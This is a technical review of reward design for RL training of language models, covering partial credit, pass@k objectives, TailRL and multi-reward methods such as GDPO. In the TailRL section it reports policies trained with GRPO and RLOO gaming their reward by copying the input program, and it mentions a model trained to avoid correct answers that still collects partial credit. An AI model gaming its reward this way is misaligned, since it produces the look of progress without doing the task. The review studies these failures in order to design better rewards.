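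The binary reward was 1 for a correct multiple-choice letter, a number within 1% of the reference or an equivalent formula. The graded reward added up five parts and limited the total to the range from −1 to 1:

- 1 for a correct answer
- 0.10 for an answer in the required box
- 0.15 for recognisable physical units
- 0.20 for a well-formed fraction in the working
- −0.25 for an answer that violates a conservation law, such as conservation of energy

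After 60 steps, the binary reward was clearly ahead on three of four benchmarks with open-ended questions and practically tied on the fourth.

| Benchmark | Binary | Graded |
|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench-Physics | 45.4% | 40.5% |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench, open-ended | 37.0% | 37.7% |

On multiple-choice questions, the graded reward led by at most 0.6 points. The comparison uses only one run per reward, and scores can vary a lot by chance. On PhysReason, the binary run in the table scored about 11 points lower than two other binary runs that differed only in their random seed. That gap is larger than the one between the two rewards, and it suggests that the table understates how well the binary reward performs.

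Yang's worked example shows a likely reason for the graded reward's poor results. Four of eight responses to a mechanics problem reach the correct answer, 19.6 newtons. All four earn the maximum of 1 under both rewards, so the graded reward's extra parts can only distinguish among the wrong responses. One wrong response gives 19.8, just outside the tolerance, and includes units but no fraction. Another gives 42.0 and includes both.

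| Response | Graded reward | Advantage, graded | Advantage, binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 19.6 (four responses) | 1.00 | +0.96 | +1.00 |
| Wrong, 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 42.0, with a fraction only | 0.30 | −0.83 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, 19.8, with units only | 0.25 | −0.96 | −1.00 |
| Wrong, no final answer | 0.00 | −1.59 | −1.00 |

The nearly right response gets a larger penalty than one that is off by more than a factor of two. If all eight responses had been wrong, the neatly written 42.0 could easily have received a positive advantage. In Yang's measurements, the graded reward changed the order of 14.3% of response pairs within a group, and in 87% of those pairs both answers were wrong.

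Yang also argues that binary rewards give the advantages the largest possible variance, 1. This doesn't distinguish them from graded rewards, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the advantages a variance of 1 in any group with unequal rewards. With the graded reward, though, part of this variance comes from ranking wrong answers by their form.

The experiment is therefore evidence against bonuses for form. It has little bearing on credit for numerical closeness, because none of the five parts measured how far a wrong answer was from the right one. Normalising each part separately would change the balance between them, but they would still not measure closeness.

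### Edit distance and the first success

The case for partial credit is strongest when the policy almost never completes the task. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) studied this with an artificial task in which a model had to learn to produce the film quotation "life is like a box of chocolates you never know what youre gonna get". The binary reward required the exact string, while the graded reward used the edit distance between the response and the quotation.

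With binary rewards, the result depended heavily on how often the model produced the quotation before training. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% of the time to 99.9%. Qwen3-1.7B started at about 0.5% and reached only 10%. Qwen3-8B never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples before training, and it never did after training either.

The edit-distance reward brought Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. A response with a few of the right words now earned a higher reward than a response with none, so the policy could approach the quotation in small steps.

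The same edit-distance reward did worse than a binary one when the model could already produce the quotation some of the time. Clay and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B to produce it 14% of the time. Training with the binary reward then raised this to 98.7%, while training with edit distance ended with fewer exact matches. They suspect the graded reward gave too little incentive to get the string exactly right. The quotation has 68 characters, so if the reward falls in proportion to the number of errors, one wrong character lowers it by less than 1.5%.

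They also tried partial credit on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. A judge model, not a program, awarded credit for reaching any of five steps in the solution, with larger rewards for later steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 4% to 92% with partial credit, but reached only 10% with a binary reward. This shows that a well-chosen score can lead a model to a solution it rarely finds. But the researchers built the score around one known solution and tested the model on the problem it had trained on, so the result is weak evidence that partial credit helps with mathematics in general.

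Even there, partial credit did not always work. The researchers had trained one version of the model to avoid the correct answer. With partial credit, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the correct answer in 128 attempts.

### Which tasks suit partial credit

Partial credit works best when a higher score means that less remains to be done. Scores based on numerical error often have this property, and so do scores based on edit distance when only one string is acceptable. The number of tests passed has it only if the tests measure separate parts of the task and no shortcut passes most of them.

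The need for partial credit also depends on how often the policy succeeds. In the quotation task, binary marks were enough for a model that succeeded a few per cent of the time at the start, but not for one that started below 1%. Once most groups contain both successes and failures, binary marks already provide a training signal, and partial credit can weaken that signal by rewarding near misses. When every attempt fails, partial credit gives no signal if all the failures earn the same score, as when none of the programs passes any test.

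The right reward also depends on how useful a near miss is. An engineer may be able to use a solver with an error of 1.2% even if the official limit is 1%, but a program that fails one competition test scores nothing. For such all-or-nothing tasks, the results with VeRPO favour adding partial credit to a binary reward instead of replacing it, and subtracting only the mean so that the rewards keep their scale. A trainer can also aim for the best graded scores in a group rather than the average, so that a few excellent responses count for more than many mediocre ones.

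Before a long run, a trainer can test whether a partial-credit score is useful by asking the model to repair a sample of its failed responses. If the responses with higher scores are no easier to repair, reinforcing them is unlikely to bring the policy closer to a correct answer.

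## Rewarding a set of answers and rare successes

Binary and graded rewards both score each response by itself, and ordinary training maximises the average score. A programmer who can test a hundred candidate programs and keep the best one cares less about that average than about whether at least one of the programs is good.

Rewarding each response separately also gives no credit for variety. Lochab and colleagues prove that every policy that gives only correct responses maximises the average reward, so which solutions survive depends only on chance and the drift towards common solutions described earlier.

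### How pass@k can fall while pass@1 rises

Losing variety among correct solutions to a question does not by itself lower pass@k on that question. With independent attempts, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which depends only on the success probability p. (In this section, k is the number of attempts and c is the number of correct responses in a group.) Pass@k can still fall across a test set if training lowers p on some questions, even while average p rises. Lost variety may contribute to this because the approach that remains after training may not work on new questions.

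*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) gives an example with two problems from the 2024 AIME. A 1.5-billion-parameter base model (the model before RLVR) solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model, known as ProRL, solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Average pass@1 on the pair rose from 11% to 41%, but if the true success rate on the second problem is zero, average pass@64 fell from 99.9% to 50%.

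Long training can make this worse. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training for 20 passes through the data instead of 5 raised pass@1 on two mathematics benchmarks only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Many published plots show an RLVR model ahead of its base model at k = 1 and behind it at large k. Yang tested whether such crossings could be due to chance. Among nine public models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response, only one showed a statistically supported crossing, and it was no longer supported after correcting for the number of comparisons.

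The token limit can also hide a crossing or create one, because it cuts off the two models' responses at different rates. DeepScaleR is another 1.5-billion-parameter RLVR model. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 31% of its base model's responses and 12% of its own. No crossing appeared at that limit, but one did at 32,000 tokens.

On 1,060 new competition problems with the 32,000-token limit, DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their base model at k = 1 but scored about two points below it at k = 128. The results did not support a loss for two 7-billion-parameter models. The loss at large k is therefore real, but smaller and less widespread than the plots suggest.

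Yang traced the loss to the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve and the trained model never did. On each of these, the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. It still failed on most of them when it was given up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue from. Other problems just as hard for the base model became several times easier.

### Pass@k as the objective

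A trainer can instead maximise the chance that a set of k attempts contains a success. Differentiating 1 − (1 − p)^k gives the gradient that also appears in the series behind MaxRL:

∇pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k−1) · ∇p

The factor (1 − p)^(k−1) is the probability that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where one more success changes the result. With k = 8, the weight is 5.6 at p = 0.05, 0.06 at p = 0.5 and nearly zero at p = 0.95. It drops below 1, the weight in ordinary training, once the policy solves a question more than about 26% of the time. MaxRL's full objective has a weight of 1/p, which never falls below 1.

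This objective changes only the weight, so it doesn't directly reward variety either. A policy that always produces the same correct solution has the maximum pass@k of 1. Any benefit for variety is indirect, because training puts less weight on a question once the policy solves it some of the time, and stops reinforcing the solutions the policy already produces most often.

### Computing the update from one group

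Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, estimate this gradient from an ordinary group of G responses, with any k up to G. Their method, PKPO, considers every possible set of k responses from the group. A response gets credit for the amount by which it raises the best reward in each set that contains it, averaged over all sets of that size. With binary rewards, a wrong response never raises the best reward and gets zero. A correct one helps only when the other k − 1 are all wrong, so its credit is

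C(G − c, k − 1) / C(G, k)

This estimate of the gradient is unbiased. The same rule works for graded rewards, where training maximises the expected best score among k attempts.

Walder and Karkhanis also derive a version that gives wrong responses some reward when their set includes a correct one, which they describe as a way to encourage exploration. Its average update is the same as that of the version that gives wrong responses no reward, so any extra exploration must come from the weight on hard questions.

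Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, apply GRPO to the sets themselves. A set earns 1 if it contains a correct response and 0 otherwise. The trainer subtracts the mean reward of all the sets and divides by their standard deviation, then gives each response the average advantage of the sets it belongs to. An early version drew sets at random, which made training unstable. The final version replaces the draw with exact formulas. If P = 1 − C(G − c, k)/C(G, k) is the share of sets with a success, then

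A(correct) = √((1 − P)/P),  A(wrong) = −c/(G − c) · A(correct)

The table shows what a correct response receives in a group of eight with k = 4. Only the ratios within a column matter.

| Correct responses | GRPO | PKPO | Pass@k Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | +0.50 | +1.00 |
| 2 of 8 | +1.73 | +0.29 | +0.52 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | +0.06 | +0.12 |
| 6 of 8 | +0.58 | 0 | 0 |

If six of the eight responses are correct, every set of four contains at least one correct response, so the group produces no update even though two responses are wrong.

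### Changing the reward or the advantage

PKPO starts from a new objective, while Pass@k Training reshapes GRPO's advantages. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, for binary rewards, these are two descriptions of one operation. Suppose an algorithm multiplies the average score of correct responses by a(p) and that of wrong responses by b(p), then subtracts the second product from the first. In a large group, those average scores are ∇p/p and −∇p/(1 − p), so the update is

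[a(p)/p + b(p)/(1 − p)] · ∇p

This is the gradient of some function F(p) whose slope F′(p) is the bracketed term, so any such reshaping of advantages maximises F(p) instead of p. A trainer can also choose F first and then give each response the advantage F′(p̂) · (r − p̂), where p̂ is the group's success rate and r is the response's reward.

Pass@k Training maximises (2/k) arcsin √(pass@k), the same transform that GRPO applies to p, while PKPO maximises pass@k itself. Both objectives have the same optimum, but they weight improvements in p differently. At k = 8 in large groups, a one-point gain in p counts 89 times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5 under PKPO, and 12 times as much under Pass@k Training.

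Choosing the questions differently can have the same effect. Kimi 1.5, a Chinese language model, was trained on questions drawn in proportion to how often it failed them. Thrampoulidis and colleagues equate this with multiplying GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong responses.

The equivalence is exact only when groups are large and there is no clipping. In a small group, F′(p̂) and the estimate of ∇p come from the same few responses, so their product is generally biased, a problem PKPO avoids.

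### What pass@k training gains, and what it costs

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 responses per question, once with k = 1 (ordinary training) and once with k = 8. The table gives averages over three runs on held-out questions. They used an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract grid puzzles. For code, the reward was the share of tests passed.

| Task and model | Pass@1, k = 1 | Pass@1, k = 8 | Pass@16, k = 1 | Pass@16, k = 8 |
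|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Gemma2-9B | 22.2% | 20.7% | 42.6% | 48.4% |
| MATH, Llama3.1-8B | 51.2% | 48.6% | 56.8% | 61.9% |
| Code, Gemma2-9B | 37.7% | 35.8% | 61.0% | 71.9% |
| Code, Llama3.1-8B | 67.4% | 63.6% | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Gemma2-9B | 2.0% | 26.7% | 8.2% | 44.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1, Llama3.1-8B | 3.3% | 29.7% | 8.0% | 43.1% |

On mathematics and code, pass@16 rose by 5 to 11 points, but pass@1 fell by 2 to 4. On the grid puzzles, both rose a lot. Ordinary training of Gemma2-9B found at least one correct answer for only 12% of the training puzzles, while PKPO found one for 84%.

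The drop in pass@1 matters because many users take the first answer. It is also puzzling, because the pass@k and pass@1 gradients point in the same direction on any single question. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to conflicts between questions. For example, with nine questions at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.05, an update might raise p by one percentage point on the hard question but lower it by 0.3 points on each of the others. Average pass@1 would fall by 0.17 points, while average pass@8 would rise by about 0.54 points because the loss on the easy questions barely affects it.

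They prove that this happens whenever the questions favoured by pass@k conflict, on weighted average, with the overall pass@1 gradient. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to maximise pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps. On held-out problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5% and pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the pass@8 and pass@1 gradients (1 if they point the same way, −1 if they are opposite) fell from +0.03 to −0.25, as their explanation predicts.

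Lochab and colleagues found a larger drop in pass@1 when they used Pass@k Training as a baseline. On all three models they trained, its average pass@1 on five mathematics benchmarks was 5 to 7 points below GRPO's, while its pass@64 was 3.1, 0.2 and 2.8 points higher.

Chen and colleagues argue that pass@k training need not harm pass@1 and can even improve it. On Enigmata, a set of logic and number puzzles, ordinary training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's pass@1 from 4.7% to 12.9%, while Pass@k Training raised it to 17.9%. Following Pass@k Training with ordinary training raised it further, to 30.8%. Much of that last gain came from one category, Crypto, where accuracy rose from 14% to 97%. The 32-billion-parameter version already solved 96% of that category after ordinary training, and its overall results differed little between training methods. Its pass@1 was 45.2% after ordinary training,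 44.5% after Pass@k Training and 46.8% after both in turn.

How far ordinary training gets helps explain the conflicting results. When it stalls with most questions unsolved, as on the grid puzzles, giving rare successes extra weight can improve even pass@1, but when it is making steady progress, the extra weight shifts training away from questions that could still raise pass@1. A sensible compromise is to start training with a large k and finish with k = 1. Walder and Karkhanis switched from k = 8 to k = 1 after 1,500 steps and got a higher pass@k at every k above 1 without lowering pass@1.

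In *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep pass@1 as the objective and change only the clipping. They noticed that a fixed clip cuts off rare correct responses about as often as common ones, even though the rare ones carry the largest advantages. Their method, GAPO, loosens the clip for rare correct responses. In its token-level version with groups of eight, a token's probability can rise by 28% before the clip acts if its response is the only correct one, and by 21% if seven are correct. On the 2024 AIME, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.0% at pass@1 with GAPO and 41.3% with a fixed clip. At pass@16 the scores were 76.7% and 73.3%, a difference of one problem. GAPO can only help when a trainer makes several updates per batch, because clipping has no effect on the first.

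### Spreading probability over correct answers

Lochab and colleagues reward variety directly. They argue that the ideal policy gives only correct responses and gives all of them equally often. If a change in conditions made some solutions unusable, this policy would keep the most probability on the rest in the worst case. Their method, Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), maximises

log p − τ · KL(u ‖ q)

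where q is how the policy divides its probability among correct responses, u is an equal division, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO gives to the correct responses in a group, divides a share 1 − τ of it evenly among them, and divides the rest in inverse proportion to their probabilities. Suppose the policy is nine times as likely to write one of the two correct responses to the cube question as the other, and τ is 0.5. GRPO would give each an advantage of +1.73, while UCPO gives +1.04 to the common response and +2.42 to the rare one. If a group has only one correct response, UCPO gives it the same advantage as GRPO.

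The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks after training on about 10,000 problems.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

UCPO had the highest average pass@64 of the seven methods compared on every model, with almost no loss in pass@1 on the two larger ones. Its correct solutions also overlapped less in their mathematical expressions. The share of expressions unique to one solution averaged 0.215 for UCPO and 0.182 for GRPO. However, some of the benchmark gains come from only a few problems. The largest, 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, is four problems out of 30.

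The theoretical analysis of collapse groups responses by reasoning strategy, but the method calculates its weights from the probability of each individual response. An oddly worded version of the usual solution can therefore count as rare and receive the extra credit meant for a new approach.

### TailRL: rewarding every level of success

Rare successes matter for graded rewards as well, where the best response may be far better than the typical one. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, generalise MaxRL to this case. Like Cai and colleagues in their work on partial credit, they treat a graded reward as many pass-or-fail checks of different strictness. For a reward r between 0 and 1 and a threshold t, let P(r > t) be the chance that a response beats the threshold. The average reward is the area under this curve:

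E[r] = ∫₀¹ P(r > t) dt

TailRL takes the logarithm before averaging:

J = ∫₀¹ log P(r > t) dt

The slope of log P is 1/P, so a threshold that the policy beats once in a hundred attempts gets 100 times the weight of one it always beats. With binary rewards, beating any threshold is the same event, so J reduces to log p.

To estimate the gradient, the trainer assigns one unit of credit to each threshold and divides it equally among the responses whose rewards exceed it. If three responses earn rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, for example, the second and third each get half a unit for a threshold of 0.4.

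| Thresholds | Responses that beat them | Credit for each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | All three | 0.2/3 = 0.067 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Those with 0.5 and 1.0 | 0.3/2 = 0.150 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | The one with 1.0 | 0.5/1 = 0.500 |

The totals are 0.067, 0.217 and 0.717. Subtracting their mean of 0.333 gives advantages of −0.27, −0.12 and +0.38. Ordinary mean subtraction would give −0.37, −0.07 and +0.43. Relative to the best response's advantage, TailRL's penalty on the middle response is about twice as large as under ordinary mean subtraction, which keeps mediocre responses from displacing excellent ones.

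The gradient of J also equals a sum over all k, where each term is the gradient of the expected best reward among k attempts, divided by k. A trainer therefore does not have to pick a value of k, which PKPO requires, although the group size limits how many terms the estimate includes. The trainer still has to choose the scale of the reward. Ramasubramanian and colleagues prove that weighting some thresholds more than others is equivalent to transforming the rewards first, so squaring every reward, for example, would change what TailRL maximises.

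#### Four experiments

The first task was to draw a box around an object in a photograph. The reward was the overlap between the predicted box and the correct one. TailRL with 16 guesses per image beat GRPO and RLOO with 1,024. There were few enough possible boxes to compute the objective exactly, and training on the exact objective did about as well as supervised training on the correct coordinates.

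In the second, a model had to find the shortest path through a text maze, with partial credit for getting closer to the goal. The researchers varied how often the model succeeded before reinforcement learning, from about 1% of attempts down to 0.01%. GRPO and RLOO did not learn reliably from the weakest starting points, while TailRL did. With stronger starting points, the three methods gave similar results. PKPO improved pass@1 from every starting point but stayed below TailRL.

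The third experiment trained vision-language models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to click on the right part of a screenshot. TailRL and RLOO had similar pass@1, but TailRL matched RLOO's pass@1024 with eight attempts on the smaller model and four on the larger. GRPO did so badly that its pass@1024 was lower than TailRL's pass@1, which makes the comparison with RLOO more informative.

In the last experiment, Qwen3-1.7B was trained to make slow C++ programs run faster. A rewritten program received a reward of zero if it failed any test and a reward equal to its speed-up if it passed them all, so the model could safely get a reward of 1 by copying the input. Before training, 74.4% of the responses were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and only 2.1% were correct and faster.

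GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the original program. More than 98% of their responses passed the tests, and their average reward was just under 1. TailRL's single attempts were less often correct, but their average reward reached 2.92. On held-out programs, the best of TailRL's 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average, compared with 0.98 times for GRPO and 0.96 for RLOO.

TailRL thus also had the highest average reward, the quantity that RLOO is meant to maximise. The other methods got stuck on copying early, although it was not the best policy by their own standard. The experiment did not include PKPO, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from TailRL's particular weights and how much from favouring the best responses in any form.

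The lower correctness matters little in this task, because a programmer can run the tests and keep the original program if every rewrite fails. In a task with neither a check nor a safe fallback, a policy that is right less often on its first attempt would be a worse choice, even if its best attempts were far better.

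## Combining correctness with format, length and other goals

A correct answer can still be poor if it uses 10,000 tokens when 1,000 would do, or calls a tool in a format that other software can't read. Developers therefore often add rewards for other goals, as DeepSeek did with its format reward. Some of these rewards stop responses from growing needlessly. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), training without a length penalty left the reasoning about as long as before, but the final answers grew rapidly because the reward favoured longer ones.

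The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each weight w sets how much that reward counts. For example, *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) used a sum of seven rewards to train models to write programs. Passing every test was worth 0.60, similarity to a reference program up to 0.30, running without errors 0.25 and speed up to 0.20. Format, syntax and compilation were worth 0.05 each. A program that runs but fails a test can score up to 0.70, while one that passes them all scores at least 0.95.

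### What the sum loses

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss of information with groups of two responses and two binary goals, such as being correct and staying under a length limit. In one group, one response meets neither goal and the other meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another group, one response meets neither goal and the other meets both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference in gap size.

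Subtracting only the mean preserves the gap, with advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But the total still doesn't show which goals a response met, since a correct response over the limit and a wrong one under it both score 1. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that with graded rewards, too, a response's GRPO advantage depends only on its total if the other responses in the group stay the same.

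### How GDPO works

Liu and colleagues propose Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), which normalises the rewards before adding them.

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group mean and divide by the group standard deviation.
2. Add the results for each response, with weights if some goals matter more.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation.

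After the second step, the advantages in the example are −1 and +1 for totals of 0 and 1, and −2 and +2 for totals of 0 and 2. The batch mean is already zero, so the third step only divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This keeps updates from growing as developers add rewards, and some runs without this step failed to converge.

GDPO recovers fewer distinctions than Liu and colleagues suggest. Within a group, its first two steps amount to a weighted sum of the rewards, with each weight divided by that reward's standard deviation, so different combinations can still tie. In one of their examples, three responses have rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one goal and (0, 0, 1) for the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's are also zero, although Liu and colleagues write that they would not be, because the first goal gives +0.71, +0.71 and −1.41 and the second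 gives exactly the opposite. GDPO mainly changes how much each goal counts from group to group.

### GDPO's results

The first experiment trained models to call tools, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The share of responses in the right format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 40.9% with GDPO and 39.2% with GRPO. Dropping the standard deviation from GRPO left the smaller model with 29.3% accuracy and no correctly formatted responses.

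Part of GDPO's gain may come from rebalancing the two rewards. In a plain sum, the correctness reward's range is six times as wide as the format reward's. GDPO puts them on a similar scale, but a larger weight on the format reward might have done the same.

For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained three models for 500 steps with 16 responses per problem. A response earned 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for staying within 4,000 tokens. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 combinations of model and benchmark, and produced fewer overlong responses in all 15. In programming with two rewards, GDPO's average share of tests passed was 1 to 3 percentage points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for running without errors, GDPO passed about the same share of tests as GRPO, but had fewer errors and fewer overlong responses.

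Later comparisons of GDPO with a plain sum gave mixed results. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, also found GDPO better when they rewarded correctness and brevity. Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, found it far worse. The table shows accuracy on mathematics benchmarks.

| Experiment | Before training | Summed rewards | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
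| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, AIME | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-7B, AIME | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, AIME | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| Wang and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, four benchmarks | 47.8% | 33.2% | 42.6% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B-Base, five benchmarks | 25.8% | 39.0% | 13.4% |
| Jiang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B-Base, five benchmarks | 33.3% | 46.3% | 14.7% |

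In the first four rows, the models already wrote long reasoning, and both methods shortened it but made the models somewhat less accurate. In the last two rows, GDPO left the models well below where they started. Yet on tool use, Jiang and colleagues found GDPO nearly two points more accurate than summed rewards. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 2% over GRPO on questions about images.

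### When a goal is almost met

Before training, Jiang and colleagues' base models stayed within the length limit in 90% and 94% of responses. A reward that nearly every response earns has a small standard deviation, so GDPO magnifies the few differences that remain. Suppose four of the eight responses in a group are correct, and one of those four is the only response that is too long. The table shows GDPO's advantages before the batch step, which would not change their signs or proportions.

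| Response | Correctness only | Summed rewards | GDPO | Summed, length bonus only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short (three) | +1.00 | +1.29 | +1.38 | +1.21 |
| Correct but too long (one) | +1.00 | −0.77 | −1.65 | +0.13 |
| Wrong but short (four) | −1.00 | −0.77 | −0.62 | −0.94 |

GDPO penalises the long correct response more than twice as strongly as the wrong ones. With graded rewards, the magnification can be far greater. Chen and colleagues argue that the tiny constant in the divisor stabilises a reward that barely varies, but it can do so only when the standard deviation is about as small as the constant. Here the standard deviation is 0.33. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) adds that when rewards are noisy and close together, dividing by the standard deviation mostly magnifies noise.

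Jiang and colleagues also tried normalising each reward separately without the batch step, and reached 38.8% and 45.4%, nearly as good as summing. Magnification alone therefore does not explain the collapse in their experiments, and the batch step, or bad luck in individual runs, must have played a part.

Summed rewards have a related problem when every response in a group is wrong. All the variation in reward then comes from the secondary reward, and *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) shows that its weight approximately cancels out when advantages are computed. As with partial credit, even a tiny bonus for brevity can produce full-sized advantages. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses the same effect in language-model agents, where a bonus that barely changes the total reward can dominate the advantages of failed attempts.

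### Alternatives to GDPO

Jiang and colleagues' method, DVAO, multiplies each normalised reward by its standard deviation before adding, which undoes the normalisation. The result is the ordinary sum minus its mean, divided by the weighted sum of the separate standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the total. Within a group, the advantages are therefore proportional to those from summed rewards. DVAO still beat summing by 3.2 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.2 on the 8-billion-parameter one.

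Hu and colleagues also keep the sum and change only the divisor, which they base on the correlations between rewards. Across four programming benchmarks, the average scores of GRPO and GDPO differed by at most 0.2 points on three of four models, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest. The new divisor beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. If methods that lose the same distinctions as a sum can outperform GDPO, those distinctions are probably not the main reason methods perform differently.

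Wang and colleagues keep GDPO's separate normalisation but reduce the weight of goals that are nearly met. They multiply each goal's weight by (1 − s)^γ, where s is the batch's average reward for that goal, as a fraction of the possible range. With γ = 0.75, a goal that is 95% met keeps 11% of its weight, and one that is 50% met keeps 59%. If the whole batch resembled the group of eight above, the advantage of the long correct response would rise from −1.65 to just above zero.

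This method reached 49.9% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for GDPO and 40.0% for DVAO in the same experiment. Its responses averaged 856 tokens, down from 2,212 before training, while GDPO's averaged only 487, so some of this method's accuracy came from allowing longer responses. Each new method did best in its own developers' tests, so none of these rankings is likely to hold for every model and reward.

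### A smaller weight or a condition

The obvious way to protect correctness is to give the secondary reward a smaller weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7-billion-parameter model, with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for length. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by at most 1.3 points, and only 0.25 clearly relaxed the constraint. For summed rewards, this is probably because the weight nearly cancels out in groups whose answers are all wrong or all correct, so those groups still push the model toward brevity at almost full strength.

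A trainer can instead give the length reward only to correct responses. A group of only wrong responses then doesn't push the model to be brief, and a long correct response always gets a higher reward than a wrong one. The table shows the effect on AIME.

| Method | Accuracy, any short response rewarded | Accuracy, only correct ones rewarded | Over limit, any short response rewarded | Over limit, only correct ones rewarded |
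|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed rewards | 50.2% | 53.3% | 2.1% | 29.2% |
| GDPO | 53.1% | 57.7% | 0.2% | 12.3% |

The condition raised accuracy by 3.1 points with summed rewards and by 4.6 points with GDPO. Without the condition, switching from summed rewards to GDPO raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The condition also allowed more long responses, though far fewer than the 85.6% before training. With the condition, lowering the weight relaxed the length constraint more predictably.

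Verma likewise recommends giving secondary rewards only for correct responses, after four variants of GDPO failed to beat a baseline that did this. These results are weak evidence against GDPO itself, because one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory.

Conditional rewards work poorly when correct responses are rare, because the policy almost never receives the secondary reward and so learns little about the secondary goal. This makes them a poor fit for format, which a model may need to learn before the verifier can find its answers.

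### Explicit length penalties

The simplest length penalty cuts responses off at a limit, so unfinished ones fail the correctness check. *TRiMS* (2026) found that a strict limit made correct responses rare and training unstable. It normalized by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's to keep the resulting advantages from becoming too large.

Another option is to reduce the reward slightly for each token, but only for correct responses. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies two faults in this approach. First, wrong responses receive no penalty, which lowers the group's average penalty, so even a correct response of ordinary length is treated as long. Second, a fixed rate per token ignores the question's difficulty.

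Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, compare penalties that adapt to the question. One of them, RLOO-LP, gives a correct response the reward

1 − α · sigmoid((L − mean)/std)

where L is the response's length, and the mean and standard deviation are those of correct responses to the same question. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With α = 0.2, a correct response of average length earns 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85.

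Another, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), penalises wrong responses as well:

reward = correctness − β · L · max(success rate, 1/G)

With β = 0.00001 and groups of eight responses, an 8,000-token response loses 0.07 if seven of the eight are correct, but only 0.01 if one is.

A method called GFPO drops long responses from training instead of penalising them. When Nohara and colleagues used it to train on the shortest eight of 16 responses, the policy's responses grew longer than they did without any length control. They suspect that the filter removed long wrong responses, so the policy didn't learn to avoid them.

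### GRPO's hidden length preference

GRPO can affect response length even when the reward doesn't depend on it, because its original formula divides each response's contribution by its length, which gives less weight to each token of a long response. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this favours short responses among correct ones and long responses among wrong ones. On hard questions, where most responses are wrong, wrong responses can keep getting longer.

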